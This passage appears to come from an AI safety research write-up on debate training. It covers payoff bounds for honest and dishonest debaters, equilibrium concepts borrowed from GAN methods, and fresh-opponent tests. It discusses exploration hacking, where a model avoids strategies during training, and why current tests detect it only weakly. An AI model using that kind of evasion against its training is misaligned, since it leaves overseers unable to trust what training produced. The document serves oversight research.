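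Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. In the same example, an honest Alice can earn at least 0.0039 against any Bob, as long as her arguments meet the conditions. An Alice who is right 90 per cent of the time earns at most about 0.0035 against a suitable Bob, but training may not have produced that Bob. A low payoff is therefore reliable evidence of failure, because a stronger Bob could only lower it further, but a high payoff may just mean that Bob is weak.

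The proof that a suitable Bob exists doesn't show how to train him, because constructing him requires the correct answers. The proof's bound on his size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion, though the bound may be far from tight.

### Which claims GAN methods can support

GAN methods can't establish that a suitable equilibrium exists that realistic models can reach. That requires a proof about the debate game. The GAN results are a reason to look for a Stackelberg equilibrium rather than a pure Nash equilibrium, which may not exist.

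They are most useful for the second claim. Damping and look-ahead steps can help training settle, and playing checkpoints against each other can reveal cycles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, which resembles taking extra discriminator steps in a GAN. As with GANs, the extra updates help only if Bob's training settles when Alice is frozen.

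Buhl and colleagues propose training Bob further against a frozen Alice and treating a stable payoff for Alice as evidence against exploration hacking. This is the fresh-opponent test, and it also makes a high payoff more convincing. The reverse test, which trains Alice against a frozen Bob, can wrongly reject a Stackelberg equilibrium, just as Farnia and Ozdaglar's test rejected GANs that produced good images. Testing a different Alice fairly means giving Bob time to respond to her, which requires a second training run for every alternative.

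No GAN method supports the third claim. A fresh opponent can show that a local equilibrium isn't global by beating the strategy training settled on, but failing to find such an opponent is weak evidence that the equilibrium is global, because the game has so many possible strategies. Exploration hacking makes the search even less reliable. A fresh Bob that starts from the same weights as the old one may avoid the same strategies, so at least some of the test opponents should come from separately trained models.
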